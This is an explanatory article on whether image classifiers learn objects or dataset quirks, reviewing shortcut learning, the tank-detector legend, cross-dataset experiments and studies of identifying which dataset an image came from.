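# Do image classifiers learn objects or the quirks of their training data?

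## Classifiers, datasets and three kinds of overfitting

An image classifier is a computer model that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "pneumonia". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, and researchers have ranked them mostly by their accuracy on a few shared collections of labelled photographs. The best known is ImageNet, whose 1,000-class subset has been the standard benchmark for image classification. A smaller one, CIFAR-10, holds 60,000 thumbnail images in ten classes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to call such benchmarks the "iron rule" of machine learning, meaning that researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

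A network can get a high score by responding to what cats look like or to something about how this particular collection of cat photographs was put together. The score is the same in both cases because of how training and testing work.

### Training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, often millions of them. The input is the pixel values of an image, and the output is a score for each label on the list; the label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Training starts from a set of images that already have correct labels. A loss function turns each answer into a penalty, close to zero when the correct label gets a high score and large when it gets a low one. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, write training as a search for the weights $\theta$ that make the average penalty over the $N$ training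 images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. In practice the software takes a small batch of images, calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. No term in the formula refers to objects, so the network can learn to use any property of the pixels that lowers the average loss, such as the shape of an ear or the colour of the carpet.

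The architecture is the design of the formula, which the engineer fixes before training. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each filter detects the same pattern at every position. It stacks these filters in layers, and later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Its layers use attention, a mechanism that lets each patch draw on information from every other patch.

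### Why a held-out test counts as evidence

High accuracy on the training images is little evidence that a classifier has learned to label new ones, since a program that stored every training image with its label would score 100 per cent on them and be useless on a new photograph. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of memorisation in neural networks, points out that it is much easier to build a classifier that labels its training data perfectly than one that labels unseen data correctly. Engineers therefore divide a collection of images at random into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, check progress during training on the validation set, and keep the test set for a single measurement at the end.

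In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) explain why a classifier's error rate on the test set is informative. Suppose the collection is a sample from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the full population of labelled images. We want to know how often the classifier would err on images from $\mathcal{D}$, but we can only measure how often it errs on the test set. The two rates nearly agree if the test set is large enough, and it need not be very large. With 2,000 images, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent puts the true accuracy between about 88.6 and 91.3 per cent.

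The argument requires that the classifier not depend on the test images. The same statistical guarantee fails for a training score because the classifier is fitted to the training images. The argument also assumes that the training images, the test images and the images the classifier will be used on all come from the same $\mathcal{D}$. A random split ensures this for the training and test sets, but nothing ensures it for the images the classifier will be used on.

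A dataset might contain equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, with a watermark on 95 per cent of the cats and 5 per cent of the dogs because most of the cat photographs came from one website. A random split leaves the watermark in about the same proportions in the training and test sets. A classifier that responds only to the watermark will therefore be right on about 95 per cent of the images in each set. The test result correctly estimates accuracy on $\mathcal{D}$, because the watermark is part of $\mathcal{D}$. A test set ten times the size would give about the same result with a smaller margin of error.

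In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network with no convolutions to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. It scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, so it had been using position. A convolutional architecture would have ruled out position, because its filters work the same way everywhere in the frame, though the network could still have counted white pixels.

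Real collections contain such cues too. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Dhar and Shamir on Yale Faces B, a set of portraits for face recognition. Dhar and Shamir cut a square of 20 by 20 pixels of blank background from the top left corner of each picture, then trained and tested a convolutional network on those squares alone. It picked the right person about 87.8 per cent of the time, against 3.57 per cent for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, the same procedure gave about 30.75 per cent against 12.5. These results show that the background contains a cue that is enough by itself for a good score, but not how far a network trained on whole faces relies on it. The Yale Faces B portraits were also taken under controlled conditions, and Erukude and colleagues note that the effect is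 substantially stronger in such collections.

### Three faults with one name

Researchers use "overfitting" for three different faults, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of the others.

In the textbook sense, overfitting means memorising the training sample. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, defines it as a model representing its data well but failing to generalise to the process that generated them. The weights encode incidental details of individual training images that do not recur in new ones. An ordinary held-out test can expose this, because accuracy will be high on the training images and low on the test images. In an example from *The Secret Sharer*, a language model's training loss on a small dataset fell steadily, while its validation loss began to rise after sixteen passes through the data.

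Adaptive overfitting comes from reusing one test set. Each time researchers keep the model with the better test score, their choice depends partly on those particular test images, so the classifier is no longer independent of the test set. This can happen even if nobody trains on a test image. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which testing enough colours of jelly bean turns up one that correlates with acne by luck. Similarly, if 1,000 programs guess at random among ten classes on the same 10,000 test images, each has a true accuracy of 10 per cent, but the luckiest will score about 11. On new images, it will drop back to about 10.

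Researchers can test for adaptive overfitting by comparing models' scores on the original test set with their scores on a second set from the same source that played no part in choosing the models. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* made this comparison across more than one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. For the standard image benchmarks, researchers had to build the second test set by hand, and a hand-built copy never comes from exactly the same distribution as the original. If accuracy falls on the copy, possible causes include reuse of the old test set and a slight difference between the images.

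The third kind of overfitting is learning regularities that hold throughout one collection of images but not outside it. A classifier that depends on the watermark does this. Its rule works on pictures it has never processed, so it has not memorised anything in the textbook sense, and nobody has tuned it to the test set. It passes one held-out test and then a second from the same source. Only images in which the cue no longer matches the label will expose the fault. These can be photographs that other people collected in another way, or the same photographs after an experimenter has removed or swapped the cue. The question of whether classifiers learn objects or quirks is about this kind of overfitting, so ruling out the other two kinds does not answer it.

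### Dataset bias, shortcuts and distribution shift

Photographs of cows usually show fields too, so if someone gathers several thousand cow pictures from the web, nearly all of them might show grass. Cows are also found on beaches, in barns and on roads, so the collection differs systematically from the full range of places where cows are found. This difference is a dataset bias, and it exists whether or not anyone trains a model on the collection.

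A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the labeled object. If a network trained on the collection answers "cow" largely because there is grass, it is using grass as a shortcut. A bias in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a given network may not use it.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images used for training and those used for testing. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *Distribution shift* describe it as a failure of the assumption that the two distributions are equal. Testing this network on cows on beaches introduces a distribution shift, which reveals the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks misclassify cows on beaches, and that a network can label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

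Cows do tend to stand on grass, so grass, unlike the watermark, is a partly reliable cue outside the dataset. A classifier that used it would do well on most farms. Dataset quirks thus range from accidents of collection, which are useless elsewhere, to ordinary context that people also use to some extent. A drop in accuracy after a shift is not enough on its own to tell which kind of cue the network relied on.

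### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most popular illustration of this is a story about the United States Army. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told in 2008, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all of another 100 photographs that they had kept out of the training set. But when the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

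The tank story is a good illustration because the held-out photographs share the weather with the training photographs, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem. There is almost no evidence that it happened, though. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), traced it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which called it a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year, in nearly the same words but without "legend".

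Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story. The earliest he could date firmly in print or broadcast is from a BBC documentary series in November 1991, though people remember hearing it earlier, in one case in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. The versions disagree on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and they appear in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. In one, the network tells the photographs apart by how a laboratory developed the film. Some versions describe a different fault, where the network fails on held-out photographs from the original batch, which would be plain memorisation.

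Branwen did find a real project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, which Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall worked on at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s and described in a 1964 paper. Neither that paper nor Kanal's later recollections mentions a failure, and Kanal recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team's earlier studies also describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have made the supposed mistake difficult. The other lead is a 2013 email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles on tank detection about 50 years earlier, and suggesting afterwards that the network had merely separated a bright picture from a dim one.

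Branwen suggests that Fredkin's question turned into a statement as people retold it. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture, as is the idea that Fredkin was hearing about Kanal and Randall's work. Branwen found no report, laboratory or named participant to confirm that a tank detector ever failed in this way. He concludes that it probably never happened, and the story should not be used as evidence about neural networks.

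He does quote a first-hand account of a very similar case. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had student workers photograph insect specimens of 54 classes in vials of alcohol. The students photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was recalling his own mistake and gave no accuracy figures.

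Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Branwen thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger for modern networks, because engineers now routinely crop, recolour and brighten training images at random, and because few simple shortcuts will work throughout a collection with a thousand classes and many photographers. Branwen's main empirical evidence is that classifiers moved from one collection to another lose accuracy but still do far better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues hold that even very large collections usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

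## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers had plenty of labelled photograph collections by 2010, but in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) found virtually no papers that trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on another. They ran this test themselves. Their classifiers, which were not neural networks, are long obsolete, but researchers still use their experimental design and some of the same photographs.

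### The 2011 experiment

Torralba and Efros chose six datasets that were in active use and had labelled objects in common. Caltech-101 contains pictures of 101 kinds of object, usually with one object in the centre of the frame. Its makers found the pictures through Google and cleaned up the collection by hand. MSRC and LabelMe were designed to show more complex scenes with several objects. PASCAL VOC 2007 came from a series of competitions with stricter rules for training and testing. ImageNet and SUN09 were newer, very large collections from the internet.

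For each dataset, Torralba and Efros trained one classifier to pick out images with a car and another to pick out images with a person. Every classifier used the same method, which counts how often various kinds of small patch occur in an image and passes the counts to a support vector machine, a standard algorithm that finds a boundary between positive and negative examples. Each training set had 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, so no dataset had an advantage in size. Each test set had 50 images with the object and 1,000 without, and they averaged the results of 20 runs.

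The scores measure average precision. The classifier ranks the test images from most to least likely to contain a car. For each image that contains a car, precision is the percentage of car images among all images ranked at least as high. The score is the average of these percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent, and a random one scores about 5 per cent because about 5 per cent of the test images contain a car.

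These are the car results for four of the six datasets. Each row is a training set and each column is a test set, except the last column, which gives the average over all five datasets the classifier was not trained on.

| Trained on | SUN09 | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 32.6 |
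| ImageNet | 11.4 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 26.7 |

Each row shows one classifier tested on images from different datasets. The ImageNet classifier scored 57.4 on new images from ImageNet, nearly as much on Caltech-101, and only 11.4 on SUN09. The SUN09 score is low partly because those images are hard for every classifier, including the one trained on SUN09.

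Comparing scores within a column is fairer, because the test images stay the same while the training set changes. On SUN09, the classifier trained on that dataset scored 28.2, and the five trained on other datasets scored between 7.5 and 14.7. On Caltech-101, the classifier trained on that dataset scored 96.9, and the best of the others scored 52.3. On PASCAL, however, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored very slightly higher than the one trained on PASCAL.

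Classifiers trained on Caltech-101 scored highest when tested on the same dataset they were trained on, at 96.9 compared with 57.4 for ImageNet. But when tested on the five other datasets, the ImageNet classifier averaged 34.4 and the Caltech-101 classifier 26.7. This comparison slightly favors ImageNet, because its five test sets include Caltech-101, which is easy. On the four datasets that neither classifier was trained on, the ImageNet classifier averaged about 30 and the Caltech-101 classifier about 25.

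Across all six datasets, average precision for cars was 53.4 when classifiers were tested on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 when they were tested on the others. The difficulty of the test sets cannot explain this drop, because every dataset has the same weight in both averages. The drop also remains when Caltech-101, the extreme case, is left out, with averages of 44.6 and 24.7. Still, 27.5 is far better than a random ranking, so the classifiers must have learned something about cars that carried over. This fits Branwen's observation that classifiers moved between collections still beat chance.

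In person classification, two classifiers averaged higher on the other datasets than they scored on their own. The one trained on PASCAL scored 20.7 on PASCAL and averaged 27.1 elsewhere, and the one trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere. But the ImageNet classifier's average was high because it scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC. On the other three datasets it scored between 8.9 and 11.8. People are easy to pick out in Caltech-101, probably because so many of its pictures are of faces. The classifier trained on MSRC scored 93.4 there, compared with 78.4 on MSRC itself. A high average on other datasets can therefore come from a couple of easy ones, so it does not by itself show that a training set is general.

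Torralba and Efros also tested detection, where the program finds the box around each object, using another standard method based on the directions of edges. For cars, average precision fell from 72.4 when the detector was tested on images from the dataset it was trained on to 44.8 when it was tested on other datasets. For people, it fell from 71.1 to 45.6. A detector scores what is inside the box, so background scenery is unlikely to be the main reason for these losses. The cars themselves differ between datasets. Caltech-101 has mostly side views, ImageNet has a lot of racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hide part of the car.

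### Four sources of bias

The size of the drop surprised Torralba and Efros, because most of the datasets came from the same place, the internet. They suggested four causes, three of which concern how images are chosen, photographed and labelled. Selection bias arises when collectors look for particular kinds of image, such as street scenes, or take whatever a keyword search returns. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the centre. Almost all the mugs in a Google image search at the time had their handles on the right. Label bias comes from vague categories, since one annotator may write "grass" where another writes "lawn".

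Negative-set bias is less obvious. A classifier learns what counts as a boat partly from pictures without boats, which are its only examples of everything else. If every boat in a collection is on water and no picture shows water without a boat, the classifier can find boats by finding water. Adding pictures of empty rivers and lakes would make that shortcut much less useful.

Torralba and Efros put off testing whether a dataset has enough negatives to rule out such shortcuts, because that would have taken a huge amount of labelled data. They did test whether each dataset's negatives were typical. They trained a detector on the positives and negatives of one dataset, then tested it on positives from that dataset and negatives from all six, keeping the number of negatives the same. Car detection fell by 20 per cent on SUN09 (from 67.6 to 53.8), 18 per cent on LabelMe and 16 per cent on PASCAL,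 and the results for people were similar. Performance on Caltech-101 did not change, probably because the dataset was too easy. Performance on ImageNet improved slightly, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of its own negatives. The average loss for cars was 8 per cent. Car detectors lost 38 per cent when the whole test set came from other datasets, so unfamiliar negatives explain only a small part of that loss.

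They also worked out an exchange rate between datasets. Write $AP_i^j(n)$ for the average precision on dataset $j$ after training on $n$ examples from dataset $i$. The value $\alpha$ of an example from $i$ on dataset $j$ is then the number that satisfies

$$AP_j^j(n) = AP_i^j(n/\alpha)$$

Torralba and Efros estimated that a LabelMe car example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL one on the PASCAL test, so it would take about 385 LabelMe examples to match 100 from PASCAL. Examples from another dataset were always worth less than examples from the test's own dataset, and on the Caltech-101 test they were worth nothing. Because average precision also rises only with the logarithm of the number of examples, Torralba and Efros calculated that a modest improvement on PASCAL, which had 1,250 car examples of its own, would take about 50,000 from LabelMe.

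The individual rates seem imprecise. Detectors trained on SUN09 and LabelMe did about equally well on PASCAL in the main experiment (42.2 and 40.8), yet the estimated value of an example is 0.72 for SUN09 and 0.26 for LabelMe.

### What a fixed learner can show

Within each task, the method and the number of training images were the same for every dataset, so differences down a column must come from the training data. But Torralba and Efros tried only one method per task, so their results don't show whether another architecture would have lost less performance. They considered the objection that the algorithms were at fault, since people learn to see in surroundings with plenty of local biases and still manage elsewhere. They answered that the data limit what any algorithm can do. If all the "cars" in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will conclude that a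 family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

A classifier may score lower on a new dataset because it relied on shortcuts, because its training set lacked some kinds of object, or because the two datasets use the same label differently. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes. For example, a classifier trained on racing cars photographed from behind might fail to recognise a saloon even if it had learned what those cars look like without relying on the background or a watermark.

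### Subtracting the bias

If every dataset is a distorted sample of the same visual world, it may be possible to estimate and remove the distortions. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, including Torralba and Efros, tried this for five categories (bird, car, chair, dog and person) using PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09.

Their classifier was linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. They assumed that the weights $w_i$ for dataset $i$ are the sum of a part $w_{vw}$ that is common to all datasets ("vw" for visual world) and a part $\Delta_i$ that is the bias of that dataset:

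$$w_i = w_{vw} + \Delta_i$$

Training finds the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_{vw}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i\rVert^2 + C_1\sum_{i,j}\xi_j^i + C_2\sum_{i,j}\rho_j^i$$

Here $\xi_j^i$ is the penalty when the common weights get image $j$ of dataset $i$ wrong, or right by too small a margin, and $\rho_j^i$ is the same penalty for that dataset's own weights. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how much each penalty counts. A very large $\lambda$ forces the biases to zero and leaves one classifier for all the datasets, while $\lambda = 0$ allows each dataset's weights to differ freely from the common ones. Khosla and colleagues used the common weights alone for photographs from an unfamiliar dataset.

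More data can make a classifier worse. For cars, classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset had an average precision of 0.743. A single classifier trained on all four datasets had an average precision of only 0.699, and the common weights reached 0.709.

The more important test used a dataset left out of training. The common weights nearly always beat a classifier trained on the pooled images, but the average improvement was 2.8 per cent for classification and 0.7 per cent for detection. These gains are small compared with the losses Torralba and Efros measured.

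The bias weights are better evidence of shortcuts than a drop in accuracy, because each dataset's own classifier used them to help find cars. The SUN09 bias put a lot of weight on the sky, since many of that dataset's cars are on highways under open sky. The LabelMe bias put more weight on streets and buildings, and the Caltech-101 bias on the middle of the picture.

### Neural-network features

By 2014 researchers could put any image through a network trained on ImageNet and use the activity of its last layers to describe the image. Earlier work seemed to imply that such descriptions had solved or nearly solved the problem of dataset bias. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) tested this on twelve datasets in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on network features called DeCAF and on older, hand-designed features, so this experiment varied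 the representation as well as the data.

For cars, the network features greatly improved the scores. A classifier trained on the toy cars in the ETH80 dataset and tested on the real cars in MSRCORID, a Microsoft collection, scored 25.2 with the old features and 90.9 with the network features. With the datasets swapped, the score rose from 9.7 to 93.8.

Cow classifiers, however, transferred poorly. With network features, one trained on MSRCORID scored 97.7 on that dataset, but 39.4 on SUN, 14.1 on PASCAL and 10.4 on ETH80. Tommasi and colleagues point out that the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to train the network included cars but not cows, so the features may be biased towards some categories.

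They then repeated the cow test with non-cow images from the training collection. The MSRCORID classifier's score on PASCAL cows rose from 14.1 to 69.4, and its average on other collections rose from about 21 to 57. Unfamiliar non-cow images seem to have caused about half of its drop in performance on other collections, a much larger share than in the 2011 experiment. This estimate is uncertain because the cows and non-cows now came from different collections, and any difference between the collections could have affected the ranking. A classifier trained on the toy cows of ETH80 barely improved.

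In a larger test with 40 classes, whether network features reduced the bias depends on the measure. With the old features, a classifier trained on Caltech-256, a successor to Caltech-101, correctly labelled about 25 per cent of images from Caltech-256, 15 per cent from ImageNet and 9 per cent from SUN. With network features the figures were 73, 56 and 20. The average relative loss on the other two datasets shrank slightly, from 51.5 to 47.9 per cent, but the absolute gap grew from 13 points to 35. Tommasi and colleagues prefer a measure based on the absolute gap and conclude that the bias became more significant. Even so, the network features are the better choice for labelling SUN's photographs, because they doubled the score there.

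Some of the remaining errors were disagreements about labels. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, and many pictures labelled "umbrella" or "laptop" also have people in them. Tommasi and colleagues found that the Caltech-256 classifier often labelled these "people", which counted as an error.

Khosla and colleagues' method mostly did better than pooling the training images when it used the old features, but mostly did worse with the new network features. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that network features capture more of the detail that distinguishes one collection from another, so the method can find less that the collections share.

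Fine-tuning, or continuing to train the network on a new dataset, did not close the gap either. A network fine-tuned on Caltech-256 scored 86.4 per cent on Caltech-256 test images, while one fine-tuned on SUN scored 37.5 per cent on the same test. It did help to let the classifier label images from the target dataset and then train it on its most confident guesses. But this requires images from the target dataset in advance, so it adapts the classifier to that dataset and is not evidence that the classifier generalises.

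### Cross-dataset tests in 2026

The four datasets that Khosla and colleagues used now make up a standard benchmark called VLCS, with 10,729 images in five categories. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) trains on one of the datasets and tests on the others, much as Torralba and Efros did. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) trains on three and tests on the fourth, and reports an average gain of 4.2 percentage points from a new training method. The advantage may depend on the set-up. On a different benchmark, with photographs held out for testing and the whole network fine-tuned, the new method scored 95.0 per cent and ordinary training scored 95.1.

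Models built for practical tasks still commonly do worse on datasets they were not trained on. According to *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026), studies on reading number plates and recognising the make and colour of vehicles consistently report worse results when the training and test images come from different sources.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2011 table is a study of object detection, *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026). Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues trained the same neural detector separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four. COCO and Objects365 contain varied everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and BDD100K contain street scenes for research on driving. The score was a stricter form of average precision, from 0 to 1, that also depends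 on how closely the predicted box fits the object. It averaged 0.319 when the detector was tested on the dataset it was trained on and 0.125 when it was tested on the others, a loss of about 61 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about whether the rows or columns of its table show the training set, but this does not affect the averages.

Chakraborty and colleagues had counted only categories that the training and test datasets shared. To find out how much of the remaining loss came from differences in naming, they scored the detectors again and accepted labels close enough in meaning to one in the test dataset. The average score on datasets the detectors weren't trained on rose only to about 0.148, so differences in naming explain little of the gap. They tested a single detector design that was about ten years old, and the strongest detectors of 2026 might lose less.

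## Telling which dataset, camera or file format an image came from

To test directly whether datasets differ, researchers train a classifier to identify the dataset each image came from instead of the objects in it. If the datasets were random samples of the same visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance on new images. A loss of accuracy on another dataset is less direct evidence, and it does not show how the two datasets differ.

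Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets and trained a linear support vector machine to identify which dataset an image came from. The best version was right for 39 per cent of new images, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images. It tended to confuse datasets of whole scenes with each other, and likewise datasets of single objects, so it was probably relying partly on the kind of picture each collector had wanted.

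Torralba and Efros tried to reduce that difference by cutting out the cars from five of the datasets and repeating the test on the cut-outs. This removed most of the scenery, but the cars still differed in type and viewpoint. Accuracy was 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A classifier can therefore identify the dataset from the object, so a high score does not by itself show that the cue is trivial.

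### The same game with web-scale collections

The datasets of 2011 were small, and their makers had different aims. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger collections that researchers use for general-purpose training. Their main test used three: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the web; and DataComp, with a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, on a million images from each. It classified 84.7 per cent of new images correctly by dataset, where guessing would get 33.3 per cent.

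They also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a pool of six. The lowest accuracy was 62.8 per cent, for CC, DataComp and LAION (the last two both come from Common Crawl). The highest was 92.7 per cent, for YFCC, CC and ImageNet.

The architecture made little difference. On the main test, four other networks scored between 77.8 per cent (AlexNet, from 2012) and 83.8 per cent (ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network), with a small vision transformer at 82.4 per cent. A version of ConvNeXt with only 7,000 weights, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, still reached 72.4 per cent.

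Liu and He checked whether the networks were just memorising images. They split YFCC at random into three "datasets" and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images in each, and no random alterations to the images during training, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, which it could only have done by memorising them. It scored about 33 per cent on new images. With 100,000 images in each, training failed. On the real datasets, more training images raised accuracy on new ones, from 72.4 per cent with 10,000 images per dataset to 84.7 per cent with a million. Each real dataset must therefore contain patterns that recur across its images.

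These regularities might have nothing to do with what the pictures show. Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail, and websites compress their files to different degrees. Liu and He tried to disrupt such low-level traces by altering both the training and the test images. Accuracy was still 80.2 per cent after strong random changes of colour, 78.1 after heavy blurring, 75.1 after adding noise and 78.4 after shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels. At 32 by 32 pixels it fell to 68.4. They concluded that the networks used more than these traces.

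They found some support for this in what the networks had learned. They froze a vision transformer that they had trained only to name which of the three datasets an image came from, then fitted a linear classifier to its features to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It got 27.7 per cent right, compared with 6.7 per cent for a network with random weights and 68.0 per cent for a standard network that had learned from images without labels. This is only weak evidence that the network had learned about the content of images, because simple detectors of edges and patterns would also help with ImageNet.

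### Removing information from the images

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated which properties of images let a classifier identify the dataset they came from. They converted the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp into forms that keep some kinds of information and discard others, and trained a new classifier on each form. Their classifier scored 82.0 per cent on unaltered images, compared with 84.7 for Liu and He's, because they trained it for less time.

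| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The unaltered image | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2 |
| A copy that a second network had compressed and rebuilt | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| A map of the distance to each point in the scene | 73.1 |
| Smooth, large-scale variation only, in grey | 70.4 |
| A map of the type of thing at each point, such as wall or sky | 69.8 |
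| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1 |
| A sentence describing the image | 63.8 |
| Boxes labelled with the names of objects | 61.9 |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| The image's average colour | 48.5 |
| Guessing | 33.3 |

Each of these figures shows how well a classifier can do with one kind of information alone. The kinds of information overlap, so the figures cannot be added up or read as shares of a total. A beach, for example, affects the outlines, depth map, description and average colour.

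Even a classifier given only each image's average colour beats guessing by 15 points, mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker than the others. The arrangement of the scene matters very little. When Zeng and colleagues cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them, accuracy stayed close to its original level. A classifier can therefore recognise the dataset from the content or texture of small patches.

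The written descriptions are the cleanest test of content, because text cannot directly carry traces of compression or resizing, except in the odd remark that a picture is blurred. Zeng and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, and trained a text classifier on its descriptions. The classifier identified the correct dataset about two-thirds of the time. They also gave the one-sentence descriptions to a single image generator and trained another classifier on the new pictures. That classifier was right 58.1 per cent of the time.

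YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, perhaps because Flickr's users tend to upload such pictures. DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds and the fewest kinds of object per picture. Its makers kept web images that resembled ImageNet's and images that matched their captions well according to CLIP, a model trained to match web images to their captions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this filtering favoured pictures of single objects and pictures containing text.

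The rows for outlines and depth maps are harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues made both before cropping and resizing the images to a common size. An outline traced on a small thumbnail stays coarse when enlarged, so these maps may contain information about the original image's size as well as about shape.

### Traces of the original resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that image size explains most of the accuracy in the modern version of the dataset-guessing game. A network usually takes images of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. If the original is 100 pixels wide, the software enlarges it by filling in the missing pixels from their neighbours, which leaves the image smooth. If the original is 2,000 pixels wide, the software shrinks it, and the result looks different from an enlarged image at the finest scale. A resized image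 therefore still contains evidence of its original size.

The three datasets differ a lot in image size. Most images around 100 pixels across are from DataComp, while CC is the most common source of those around 640. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs, which scored between 84.2 and 86.5 per cent. The images the networks got wrong mostly had sizes that are common in more than one dataset. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since size may be correlated with content. Product pictures in web shops, for instance, may tend to be small.

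Their best evidence comes from abstract textures with no objects in them, which they generated at 100 by 100 and 640 by 640 pixels and gave to the trained networks. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the 1,000 small textures to DataComp. They assigned between 493 and 571 of the 1,000 large ones to CC and no more than 260 to DataComp. The textures had no content that could explain this change, so the networks must respond to traces of image size. It is less clear how much these traces matter for an ordinary photograph, because a texture gives the network hardly anything else to use.

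Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to weaken the traces by shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224. Networks trained on these images scored between 68.4 and 71.6 per cent, a loss of about 13 to 18 points. This loss may overstate the role of the traces, because shrinking also removes real detail, or understate it, because some traces survive. Liu and He's network scored 78.4 per cent on images shrunk further, to 64 by 64. It had a hundred times as many training images, so the results are not strictly comparable, but its score is hard to reconcile with the view that most of the accuracy depends on resizing.

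In a third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on these differences scored between 88.5 and 89.4 per cent, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. The differences contain some content, because shrinking a photograph removes fine detail such as the edges of objects, but Saleknia and Sabokrou treat them as pure effects of resizing. The experiment shows that fine detail is enough to identify the dataset, as Zeng and colleagues had also found, but it does not separate the traces of resizing from the content.

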